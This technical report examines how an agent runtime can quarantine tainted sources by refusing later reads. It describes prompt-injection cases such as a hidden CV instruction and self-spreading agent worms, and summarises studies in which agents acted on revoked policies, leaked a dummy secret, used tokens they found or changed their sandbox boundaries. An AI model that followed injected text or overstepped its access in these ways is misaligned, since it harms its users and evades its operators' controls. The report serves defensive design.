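# Quarantining tainted sources for AI agents: can a runtime stop later reads of flagged material?

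## What it means to quarantine a source for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. These actions include reading files, fetching web pages, running commands and sending messages, so an agent takes in much text that neither its user nor its developer wrote. Some of that text is hostile, and sometimes nobody finds out until the agent has saved it, summarised it or copied it elsewhere. A source is anything whose content can reach the model, such as a file, page, message or memory record. It is tainted if an untrusted party wrote or influenced it. Quarantining a source means recording that it is tainted and having the software around the model limit what the agent may do with it from then on. The record protects the agent only if something checks it each time the agent returns to the material.

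### How an agent comes to read a file

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools and an outside environment. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching or reading a file. Execution tools change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The runtime, also called the harness, is the ordinary software that connects these parts.

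Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime combines general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request into a text called the context, which it sends to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. If the output is a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer.

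A model requests a file by producing text that names it, and the runtime decides whether to open it, so the runtime is the natural place to refuse a read. The conversation history matters as much, because material can stay there after it is read. In Codex, each request carries the whole conversation so far, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A web page that entered the context at the third step is therefore still there at the fortieth, unless the runtime has shortened the conversation in between. Codex does this past a certain length by replacing the history with a smaller set of items that represents it, a step called compaction.

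Leaving old text unchanged also saves computation. OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only for an unchanged prefix, so when a permission setting changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a message about the change instead of editing earlier ones. A runtime that handled a new flag the same way would add a warning after the tainted text and keep sending both to the model.

### Why the model cannot do the separating

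In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no direct access to the agent puts instructions into a page or document that the agent will later retrieve. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that line as an instruction instead of as data.

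Databases once had a similar weakness, which parameterised queries fix. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the values, so the database engine cannot mistake one for the other, whatever the values contain. Language models have no such mechanism. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved page all become a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) states that in agents, the same layers process sources of very different trustworthiness, with no hard boundary between them.

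Developers try to restore the boundary with role tags, which mark a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model identifies roles by these tags. They wrapped identical web text in the tags of five roles and trained a classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected the activations. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of one role scored 85 per cent for that role under the correct tags, 83 per cent without any tags, and 85 per cent under the tag of a different role. These figures come from one conversation on one model, though the paper reports the same pattern in others. Measured role confusion also predicted the success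 of attacks that tried to make an agent leak data. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

Training does help models resist prompt injection. When Ye and colleagues hid a standard injection in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2 per cent of trials. They attribute such results to models having learnt familiar attacks, and they cite red-team work in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters, role labels and written warnings are also good practice, but they "do not create a hard security boundary". The survey lists research that might one day provide one, such as typed regions of the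 context whose content cannot carry commands. If that work succeeds, an agent could use the facts on a hostile page without following the commands in it, and much of the case for refusing reads would disappear. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, and advises designers to rely on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do.

Quarantine for an AI agent has to treat reading itself as risky. In most computing, a hostile text file does nothing until a program executes it, but when an agent reads the file, the text reaches the component that chooses the agent's next action. For this reason, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that reads can be more dangerous than writes. An exposed read, in the paper's terms, is one that delivers content to a model or another interpreter with authority to act. Delivering a free-text summary of the content also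 counts, because the summary can include an instruction from the original. In an opaque read, ordinary code handles the file and returns only a bounded result, such as a hash or an error code. For example, a backup program can copy a hostile file and report a checksum without exposing the model to the file's text.

### Detecting, flagging, telling and refusing

Suppose a purchasing agent saves a supplier's web page in its workspace as vendor.md at 09:40. At 09:50 it writes a short summary of the page to its long-term memory. At 10:00 a scanner flags the page as tainted. At 10:20 the user asks for an order, and the agent needs the supplier's details again. Assume the flag is correct and the page contains an attacker's instructions. How often scanners are right is a separate question from what happens after a correct flag.

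A scanner can detect that a page is hostile, but this doesn't show what effect the page has already had. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and a detector trained on the first may not reveal the second. At 10:00 the operator knows that the page is hostile, but not whether it swayed the agent at 09:40 or shaped the summary at 09:50.

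Flagging a source means recording the verdict, perhaps as a row in a database or a field on a memory record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a common design in which the agent receives a record's text without its status, and reports that some memory systems kept returning records already marked as revoked. Unless some code checks the flag when the agent later reads the record, the agent behaves as if the record had never been flagged.

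Telling the model to avoid vendor.md puts the verdict in its context, but other text there can outweigh the warning. If the runtime supplies the warning along with the page, the model still reads the flagged material. A warning alone works only if the model complies and recognises the same material under another name. David C notes that marking external content as data makes injection harder, so a warning is worth having as a second layer.

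Refusing the read is the only one of the four acts that counts as enforcement. When the model requests vendor.md, the runtime checks the flag before opening the file and puts an error message in the context instead of the file's contents. Because the text never reaches the model, the block doesn't depend on how the model assesses the page or how skilled the attacker who wrote it was.

To quarantine a source, a runtime has to refuse the read before it happens. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and allows or blocks each one, whereas some tools observe events and react afterwards. An alarm raised a second after the agent has read vendor.md may still stop an email from going out, but it cannot remove the text from the model's last step.

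### The reference monitor

Computer security calls this kind of gatekeeper a reference monitor. Anderson (1972) proposed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. A reference monitor checks every reference a running program makes to data, programs or devices against a list of what that program's user may reach. It also checks the kind of access, so a program with only read permission cannot write.

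Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. The second requirement is close to complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, under which every access must pass through the check. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) builds on both ideas and puts a monitor of this type on an agent's tool calls.

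The monitor is not tamper-proof if the purchasing agent can edit the list of flags, and an agent with a shell can often edit a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who described cases in which an agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

A quarantine has the advantage of a small check, since looking up whether an identified source is on a list takes a few lines of code, whereas judging whether an action is safe takes something closer to understanding. AgentBouncer sends any request that its prepared profile does not cover to a language model, which judges necessity and safety. That may be a sensible way to handle novel requests, but nobody can test a language model exhaustively. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* keeps models out of the decision and relies on a fixed function of one string, though an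 adversary can get round its pattern matching and it is only partly tamper-proof, as the paper acknowledges. A quarantine has some of the same difficulty, because the runtime must identify a source before it can look it up.

Constant invocation is the hardest of the three, as Anderson's account of the machines of his day shows. Their memory protection generally applied to users' programs but not to the operating system, which could access anything, so an attacker could bypass the protection by getting the operating system to act on his behalf. Anderson therefore required the monitor to cover the operating system too. An agent runtime has a similar gap if it checks every tool call the model requests but loads memory records, start-up files and old conversation into the context unchecked. The monitor's position also matters. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the layer where the runtime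 dispatches tool calls observes only the actions that the agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", such a monitor does not detect the script opening vendor.md.

To save effort, AgentBouncer stores its decisions and reuses them for the rest of the run. A quarantine that did this would have to discard any stored permission to read a file when that file was flagged. Otherwise, permission granted at 09:45 would still let the agent read the file at 10:20, even if it had been flagged in between.

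### Two uses of the word

The literature on agents uses "quarantine" for two nearly opposite arrangements. Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposes a pair of models. A privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted input. A "Quarantined LLM" reads the untrusted content and has no tools, because the design assumes that the content may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. When the user asks for a summary of an email, the controller has the quarantined model write it and stores the result under a label such as `$VAR2`. The privileged model handles the label and never sees the text.

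In this report, "quarantine" means flagging a source and having the runtime enforce a rule that restricts who can read it, much as antivirus software isolates a suspicious file. Willison instead quarantines the reader, a model without tools that can read hostile text freely. This report calls that model an isolated reader. The two approaches can work together. For example, a rule may forbid the main model to read vendor.md but let an isolated reader extract a phone number from it.

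### How vendor.md could come back

At 10:20 the supplier's text, or something made from it, could reach the purchasing agent's context in quite a few ways:

- The model asks for vendor.md by name through the file-reading tool.
- A shell command or script prints the file, or a search across the folder returns matching lines from it.
- An editing tool changes one line of vendor.md and returns the surrounding lines to confirm the change.
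- A tool outside the runtime's control reads the folder. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that tools from separate servers must enforce their own limits.
- The agent fetches the supplier's page from the web again, or a search engine returns an extract.
- The memory system returns the summary from 09:50 because it resembles the new request.
- The runtime loads a start-up or instruction file into which the agent copied some of the supplier's details before 10:00.
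- The agent opens a derived copy, such as a renamed file or a draft order, or receives one in a message from another agent.
- The session is still the one from 09:40, and the page is in the conversation history or in the compaction summary that replaced it.

A block on the path vendor.md stops the direct request, and also stops the shell command if it is enforced at a low enough level of the system. It doesn't affect the memory record, which is a separate object with its own wording and may not mention the file. It also doesn't cover a new copy made by fetching the page again, because that copy was never stored at that path. The conversation history is the hardest route to block because it involves no new read. The agent read the page twenty minutes before it was flagged, and the runtime resends its text to the model with every call.

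## What happens when a flag is recorded but not checked

The purchasing agent could read the supplier's text again through its memory system. When a record is replaced, many memory systems use soft revocation, which marks the old record as invalid but keeps it so that an auditor can later see what the system held on a given date. The mark works like a flag. Shen and colleagues tested whether a store would still return a marked record, and whether an agent would then act on it. Their records were company policies that newer policies had replaced, not hostile pages.

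### How the experiment worked

The study covers five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which shares Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers wrote nine scenarios in which an old record permits something harmful and a new one forbids it. For example, one old policy lets staff send personal data to outside vendors, and another lets a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. In each trial, a user asks an ordinary question, the store returns the records most similar to it, and a model chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers tested nine models from six vendors, running each model ten times on every scenario. Each pairing of a scenario and a model is a cell, so each configuration of a memory system has 81 cells and 810 trials.

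The researchers added records to the store in one of two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both policies in the system's own format and supplied the mark themselves. In indirect insertion, they gave the system plain text saying that the policy had changed, and the system had to infer that the old record was void. Direct insertion therefore tests whether a store acts on a mark, and indirect insertion also tests whether the store creates one. A scanner flagging vendor.md is closer to direct insertion, because a program outside the model has already identified the record.

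### Three forms of failure

| System | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returns the marked record, status visible | Marks the old record in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | Offers no way to write a marked record | Marks it in 6 of 9 scenarios, hides the status |
| mem0, default setting | Withholds the marked record | Never marks it |
| mem0, one setting changed | Returns the marked record, status visible | Never marks it |
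| langmem | Deletes the old record | Never marks it |
| cognee | Deletes the old record | Never marks it |

The first failure is that the system never records the revocation. When mem0, langmem and cognee had to infer the change from text, they stored both policies and marked neither as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. A check at retrieval cannot help, because both records look current.

Zep is an example of the second form. It often recorded the revocation but left the status out of everything it returned, so an application built on it had no field to filter on. The researchers found the marks only by reading Zep's underlying store. An operator who did the same would see a correct mark and might conclude that the record was no longer being used.

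The third form is a mark that the application can read but that retrieval ignores. Graphiti behaved this way by default, and mem0 did after the researchers changed one setting. Both systems returned the revoked record in 81 of 81 cells and ranked it above its replacement every time. Similarity search doesn't check whether a record is still valid. The researchers attributed the ranking partly to wording, because the old policies tended to use more absolute language, which similarity search favours.

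An application can fix this third form without the vendor's help by adding a condition to its query. The second form needs either a change from the vendor or a separate list of revoked records that the application keeps. Finding out which form a store has is cheap. The whole project took 49,121 model calls, cost about $79 and ran on a laptop.

### What the agents did with the revoked record

Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1 per cent) on the two systems that returned the marked record. The rate was 44.2 per cent on Graphiti and 42.1 per cent on mem0. It varied much more between models, from 15.0 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the more capable models were not reliably safer.

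The researchers then tried several defences on the same trials. An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2 per cent. The model received the text of both policies without their status or dates, so it had to guess which one was superseded. GLM-5.2 did no better with the instruction than without it, and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse.

An output filter, which judges the chosen action before it takes effect, reduced the rate to 18.1 per cent. That figure overstates how well the filter would work in a real deployment, where it would not have the text of the revoked records that the researchers gave it to help decide what to block.

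Filtering at retrieval, so that only records without the mark were returned, reduced unsafe choices to 0 in 1,620 trials. That result alone cannot rule out a small failure rate, but zero is also what we would expect, because the old policy never entered the context and the model had only the current one to follow. Agents also made no unsafe choices in 2,430 baseline trials where the context contained no revoked record.

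The 43.1 per cent average depends heavily on which nine scenarios were chosen. In four of them, nothing in the system prompt opposed the unsafe action, and agents took it in 81.0 per cent of trials. In the other five, the prompt expressly forbade it, and the rate was 12.9 per cent. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the prohibition. One scenario, about deleting backups, accounts for 83 of the 116 failures in the second group. Its rule was the only one with an exception, for deletions that the chief information security officer had approved in writing, and its old policy was the only one that contained a claim to precedence. In another scenario, no agent deleted the compliance logs, which the researchers attribute to the models' training to refuse plainly harmful acts.

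### One setting on mem0

A comparison within mem0 gives stronger evidence about the cause. Two runs used identical data and differed only in a retrieval setting that controls whether searches return expired records. By default, mem0 withheld the old policies, and agents made no unsafe choices in 810 trials. With the setting reversed, they made 341. The change moved 39 of the 81 cells from safe to unsafe and none from unsafe to safe. In the other 42, agents chose safely even when mem0 returned the revoked policy.

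Because the records and models were the same in both runs, the difference must come from retrieval. An operator can therefore safely keep old records, such as a flagged page preserved as evidence, as long as ordinary searches leave them out. But a single configuration change can switch off this protection without altering a record or its mark.

The same result qualifies the main claim in Shen and colleagues' abstract, that no system enforces revocation by default. Under direct insertion, mem0 did enforce it by default, and the headline figures show mem0 as exposed only with its filter turned off by the researchers. Of the four systems that accepted direct insertion, only Graphiti returned a marked record with its default settings. The paper's conclusion says instead that no system enforces revocation in every case, which fits the data better because even mem0 failed when it had to identify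 the revocation itself.

### Saved decisions, second agents and tools

In the main experiment, each agent read once, decided once and saved nothing. Three further experiments on Graphiti, in the appendix, relax those limits.

In the first, an agent that had chosen the unsafe action saved its decision to the store, and new agents then took on related tasks with the retrieval filter on. When the researchers wrote the decision as an explicit record, Graphiti kept it as current in all 356 runs. The next agent acted unsafely in 71.6 per cent of those runs, and a later one in 83.1 per cent. The filter still removed the old policy, but it let the saved decision through because nobody had marked the decision as revoked.

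The effect was far smaller when the decision passed through Graphiti's ordinary process for taking in text. The system stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded without being told to. The next agent acted unsafely in 7.5 per cent of all 358 runs, but in 19 of the 22 runs where the decision remained active. The risk therefore depends heavily on how an application saves its agents' notes. A flag on vendor.md does not mark the purchasing agent's 09:50 summary.

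The second experiment added a reviewer, an agent that queried the same store in its own words for the action the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent was wrong, the reviewer agreed with it in 341 of 354 runs, partly because its own search had returned the same revoked policy. The first agent's saved decision also contributed: agreement fell from 96.3 to 81.7 per cent when that agent saved nothing. Filtering every agent's reads reduced unsafe choices to zero. If a team filtered only the first agent's reads, the reviewer would still rely on the revoked policy.

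In the third experiment, the researchers gave agents a dummy secret and decoy tools, including a shell and an outgoing channel. Without a defence, agents called a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, and the secret reached a report or an outgoing channel in 9. With the retrieval filter, agents called a dangerous tool in 8 runs and never leaked the secret. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands but left the revoked policy in the context had almost no effect, with dangerous calls in 62 runs and leaks in 7. It refused a command in only 9 runs, and no agent got round a refusal. The guardrail did not classify most of the harmful actions as dangerous.

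Shen and colleagues conclude that filtering what an agent reads is the defense that works. In their data it did better than the guardrail they tried, but that guardrail had a narrow list, and a stricter limit on tools might have prevented more. A filter also achieves less if it is applied after an agent has saved its decisions. After one agent had taken a dangerous action and recorded it, a second agent repeated the action in 42 of 62 cases, and still did so in 13 with the filter applied to its read.

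### Old policies and hostile pages

None of these records came from an attacker, so the results apply only partly to tainted sources. A store's retrieval code determines whether it returns a marked record, and a plain similarity search ignores who wrote the record and why someone marked it. Graphiti's default search would probably treat a page marked as hostile the same way as an expired policy.

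Agents might act on an attacker's record more or less often than they did on the old records in these trials. Here the models saw two company rules that appeared to have equal standing, and the old one had once been genuine. A model might find an attacker's instruction more suspicious, or the attacker might have worked hard to make it persuasive. One of the nine scenarios comes close to this case because its old record tells the agent to grant access. Agents obeyed it in 63.9 per cent of trials, but this is a single text written by the researchers, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

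The difference in origin also affects which checks can help. Many defenses against poisoned memory record where each item came from, known as its provenance, and reject items from untrusted sources. Every old policy in this study would pass such a test because the company wrote it. The test might reject vendor.md from the start, but if the runtime trusted the supplier at 09:40, a check made only when the agent saves the page would let it through. In both cases, the runtime needs to check the item's current status at 10:20.

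### The researchers' guard

Shen and colleagues also built a guard, code between the agent and its memory system that inspects each set of results. The guard first withholds any record that the store has marked as revoked. It then searches the remaining records for pairs that seem to concern the same subject but contradict each other, and withholds the older record in each pair. To find contradictions, it compares the words the two records share, then looks for opposites, negations and differing quantities.

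When an early version of the guard could not determine which of two records was older, it used their order in the search results, which reflects relevance rather than age. On a store that supplied no dates or status, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, raising the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100 per cent. The present version keeps both records in such cases and reports the conflict.

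The guard's designers evaluated it on scenarios they wrote themselves. Where a mark was visible, the guard allowed 0 unsafe actions in 1,620 trials, the same as the retrieval filter. They point out that this is not independent evidence, since the guard's first stage reads the same field as the filter. The second stage matters when no mark exists. Under indirect insertion, the retrieval filter had allowed 5 and 24 unsafe actions in 810 trials on the two mem0 configurations, and the guard allowed none. On Zep, the guard reduced the count only from 364 to 315. On cognee and Graphiti, it did slightly worse than no defence. It also withheld valid material, including 6 of the 24 current records that mem0 returned with its setting changed.

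The first stage is useful for a quarantine because it looks up an existing verdict. The second stage is less useful, since a page can be hostile without contradicting anything else in the store.

### Rules that the model reads

The weak result for prompt instructions matters beyond memory systems, because developers often control coding agents with a file of written rules in the project folder, which the runtime loads into the context. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public rules files for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which also has a built-in `deny` control that blocks an action before the agent can take it. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules Yan extracted matched one of Claude Code's documented controls, depending on how close a match had to be. The extraction missed about a third of the eligible rules, so the range describes only those it found.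 A developer who writes "do not read vendor.md" in such a file is not told whether anything will enforce it.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a rules file with an enforced block. Dhuri gave three coding agents small programming projects that each contained a temptation to overstep, such as a route marked "do not use", a destructive command with a powerful access token within reach, or a planted instruction to send a token to another address. A gate between the agents and a mock service filtered requests using a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a model.

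Agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it. All five came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked them all. In the runs without a gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45, though the service refused three of the seven.

These figures cannot show whether the rules file made a difference. Dhuri had planned to run agents with and without the file, and each of those with and without the gate, but an error in his script put the gate in front of all those runs. The only agents that worked without a gate had a neutral file with no relevant rules. The gate's perfect record is also less impressive because Dhuri knew the forbidden routes in advance and could list them. How seldom the agents tried those routes may be more informative, but it leaves a small study with little to compare.

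The file seems to have had some influence. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. The file's effect also varied between agents. On a separate set of programming tasks, Codex applied one of the file's rules more strictly than the other agents did, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. A written rule can thus change an agent's behaviour substantially, but whoever writes it cannot be sure how each model will interpret it.

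Dhuri's gate checked outgoing requests, whereas a quarantine checks incoming content. In most runs with a planted instruction, the agent could read the instruction, and the gate acted only if the agent tried to follow it. The exception was one project in which the gate removed the instruction from the service's reply before the agent received it. This is the closest the experiment comes to blocking a read, but it covers too few runs to show how well the method works. Dhuri also cites a more direct comparison from ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks and 67.0 per cent with the same rules in the prompt alone.

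Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training body, already recommend limiting each search to what the user may see and filtering the results before they enter the context. This is professional advice about protecting confidential data, not a measured result, but it places the filter where Shen and colleagues found it effective.

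### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A working filter can still miss some of the material it should cover, as a fault in Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, shows. Microsoft 365 lets an organisation label emails and documents as confidential, then set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing them. John (2026) reports in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a code error that had let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies.

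The label and the rule were both in place. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), which quotes Microsoft's service advisory, reports that items in other folders did not seem to be affected. An administrator who tested the policy on a labelled message in the inbox would therefore probably have seen Copilot refuse it. The fault may also have exposed more than the user's own writing, since sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they answer, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out.

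This was a failure of confidentiality and involved no attacker's text. In the published accounts, the assistant processed emails in the users' own folders that it should have skipped, with no report of strangers reading them. But a quarantine relies on the same step that failed here, in which software must check an item's label before passing the item to a model.

Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued its advisory on 3 February. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix. An Office365ITPros writer, whose organisation was on the affected list, had not noticed anything until a reader left a comment. When he tested the policy after the fix, Copilot replied that it had found an internal message on the subject but could not disclose its contents because of the label. Before the fix, a user would have received an ordinary summary, with no sign that a check had failed.

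## Writing the rule for later reads and edits

A runtime that checks flags also needs a rule for what a flag forbids. Forbidding every operation on vendor.md would stop backups and virus scans as well as the agent. A rule that only stops the agent from obeying the file would be closer to the aim, but ordinary code cannot check whether the agent is obeying it. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang propose a rule about the order of three events. A tainted write puts attacker-influenced text into a file, an exposed read later gives that text to a model, and the model then takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message. The runtime can prevent the harm by breaking this sequence at any point.

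Zha and Wang developed the rule while studying text that spreads from agent to agent. In isolated tests on three unnamed open-source frameworks, a single message led an agent to save the attacker's text in a file that the runtime reloads on a schedule. The next reload returned the text to the agent, which passed it to others over a shared channel. These chains reached three agents without human involvement.

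Removing either permission alone helped only partly. An agent that could not send messages still kept the text in its files, and one that could not write files still passed it on. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also stopped the agent's normal work. Each read and write was legitimate on its own, so the rule has to apply to the sequence.

### The terms of the rule

Zha and Wang count a read as exposed if the text goes straight into a model's context or is passed to a memory loader, a configuration loader, a workflow engine or another agent. The read counts even if the text changes nothing, because no general procedure can determine whether the text influenced a decision.

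Parsing, compiling and format checking can be opaque reads, depending on what the program returns. A compiler that returns "syntax error, line 12" has made an opaque read, but one that also prints the text of line 12 has made an exposed read.

A file is tainted if its current version is attacker-controlled, came from outside, or derives from a contaminated context. By this definition, vendor.md was tainted when the agent saved it at 09:40, twenty minutes before the scanner flagged it. A context becomes contaminated when it first makes an exposed read of untrusted material, and it stays contaminated until a procedure outside the model clears it.

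An action is high-risk if it can make tainted influence persist, spread or execute. High-risk actions include sending messages, running shell commands, changing permissions, and writing to configuration, trusted memory or files that load automatically. Placing an order with a supplier would count because it sends a message to an outside system.

### Permitted and forbidden traces

A trace is a list of operations in the order they happened. Checking one file involves only the exposed reads of that file (R) and the tainted writes to it (W). The trace is safe for that file if these operations, in order, have the form `R*W*`, where `*` means zero or more. This means no exposed read of the file comes after a tainted write to it.

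Suppose vendor.md began as a note the user typed. The agent reads it at 09:20 and 09:30, then overwrites it with the supplier's page at 09:40. At 10:10 a backup program computes the file's checksum. This read is opaque, so it doesn't count, and the remaining sequence, R R W, is safe.

In the purchasing example, the agent saves the page at 09:40 and asks to read it at 10:20. The trace is W R, which the rule forbids no matter how much time or unrelated work separates the two events. The memory record written at 09:50 has its own trace, which is also W R if the memory system returns the record at 10:20. The runtime can detect that violation only if it recorded the 09:50 write as tainted.

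The condition has no symbol for cleaning a file, so after one tainted write it forbids every later exposed read, even if someone has since replaced the file's entire contents. It also does not depend on what the agent could do with the text.

### The rule that the runtime enforces

Zha and Wang therefore give the runtime a more practical rule, which is to deny a read when the file is tainted, the read is exposed, and the current context still has unrestricted access to high-risk actions. The runtime still allows opaque reads.

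They present this rule as enforcing the trace condition, but it permits some traces that the condition forbids. Suppose the user asks at 10:20 only for the supplier's opening hours. The runtime could turn off ordering, email, the shell and every other high-risk action, then let the model read vendor.md and answer. The trace is still W R, which the condition forbids, but the rule allows the read because the model can do little harm. The rule also depends only on the file's current version, so a clean replacement makes the file readable again.

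The runtime rule is stricter in one respect. If the user drops a downloaded page into the folder, the trace may contain no tainted write, in which case a first exposed read would satisfy `R*W*`. The runtime rule would refuse that read because the file came from outside.

Letting a restricted agent read the file is safe only if the restrictions last as long as the text can influence the agent. Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) supports this with proofs checked by software. It compares small models of agents with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. An agent has integrity, as the paper defines it, if an attacker can cause only sequences of actions that the reference agent could also produce. One agent failed this test because it regained its tools at the start of each new task while the injected text was still in its context.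 Starting a fresh session for each task fixed the problem.

### What the theorem proves

Zha and Wang's theorem states that attacker-controlled content cannot complete the sequence of a tainted write, an exposed read and a high-risk action, no matter how many agents or files the sequence spans.

The first covers content that returns through a file. Once a file has received a tainted write, a later exposed read would produce the sequence W R (a write followed by a read), so the runtime refuses the read. The second covers content that arrives from outside with no earlier write, such as a web page the agent has to read. The runtime allows this read but marks the context as contaminated and then denies high-risk actions.

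The first case relies on the stricter trace condition, but the runtime rule lets a restricted agent read a tainted file. Treating such reads under the second case would repair the proof, since they also contaminate the context. The second case's argument works for every exposed read of tainted material, so reducing the agent's powers would be enough for the theorem, without refusing any reads. Refusing reads still has practical benefits, because it lets the agent keep its powers and adds a second barrier in case the list of high-risk actions is incomplete.

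The proof assumes that the runtime denies every high-risk action from a contaminated context, but the design lets a person approve such actions. The guarantee therefore depends partly on that person's judgement.

### Which assumption carries the result

The theorem depends on complete mediation of exposed reads and high-risk actions. It also requires labels that persist across sessions and stay with a file when its path changes. It assumes conservative propagation, so everything a contaminated model writes counts as tainted. Zha and Wang add that the system must start from a verified clean state and that the model must not be able to clear labels.

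Dropping any one of the three main assumptions breaks the guarantee. Without complete mediation, a script could print vendor.md unchecked. Without persistent labels, renaming the file would make it appear clean. Without conservative propagation, the 09:50 summary would enter memory as a clean record. The runtime would then treat the 10:20 read as ordinary, neither case of the proof would apply, and the order could go out under the attacker's influence.

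The rule depends mainly on propagating the label. The attack survives because text changes form as it moves, and the theorem covers chains of files only because it assumes that the label follows every change. In the proof, any file that brings tainted content back must have received a tainted write. For a paraphrase written by the model, this restates the propagation assumption. An engineer can satisfy that assumption by labelling everything a contaminated model produces, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls sound but possibly "overly conservative".

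If the runtime treats web pages as clean until a scanner flags them, it also treats the context that produced the 09:50 summary as clean. Flagging vendor.md at 10:00 doesn't change the summary's label, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. Zha and Wang avoid this by treating all outside material as untrusted from the start, which restricts many more sessions than a scanner would.

### How well the defence worked

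Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of their three frameworks and report that it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. The runtime refused scheduled reloads of tainted files, stopped agents from overwriting protected configuration, kept free-form text out of trusted memory, and prevented contaminated agents from forwarding messages. They also report that agents continued to handle ordinary requests.

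The preprint does not report the number of trials or the rate of wrongly refused operations, and it leaves measurements of delay for later work. The results show that the mechanisms can stop these particular attacks, but not how often a working agent would trigger the rule or how well the defence would work against an attacker who had adapted to it.

Blocking sensitive actions whenever the context contains untrusted material can also block actions the user wants. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested a simplified defence of this kind, which represents the general approach but does not reproduce Zha and Wang's system. It blocked all three scripted attacks and allowed all four harmless workflows, but none of those workflows combined untrusted text with a sensitive action that the user wanted. It allowed none of the 13 further cases that did, such as paying a trusted bill while an untrusted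 note was in the context.

Ouyang and Hou's own method checks where each important value in an action came from. It completed 9 of the 13 actions and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. Ouyang and Hou designed both the cases and the competing method, so the exact numbers matter less than the reason for the refusals. A rule that checks only whether a context is contaminated cannot distinguish a payment based on the trusted bill from one based on the note.

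### Applying the rule to edits

An edit is usually both a read and a write. To replace one phrase in vendor.md, an editing tool must open the file and find the phrase. The read is opaque if the tool returns only "one replacement made", but exposed if it returns the surrounding lines so that the model can check the result. The read can also be exposed when an edit fails, because some tools quote the closest match to help the model recover. The runtime therefore has to apply the read rule to everything an editing tool returns, including error messages.

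Suppose a new, clean session corrects the supplier's phone number in vendor.md and leaves the rest of the page alone. If the runtime labels a file according to who last wrote to it, it will now label vendor.md clean even though the attacker's text is still there. Adding a blank line would have the same effect. The trace condition avoids this mistake because a clean edit doesn't erase the earlier tainted write. For the runtime rule to give the same protection, an edited file should stay tainted if either the remaining text or the new text is tainted.

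A builder has three main options:

| Policy | What the model receives | Flag after the edit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all edits | A fixed refusal | Remains | Nobody can correct the file through the agent |
| Allow full replacement by trusted code | A success or error code | Cleared for the new version | Requires a clean source for the whole file |
| Allow edits that keep the flag | A success or error code | Remains | The model cannot inspect the result |

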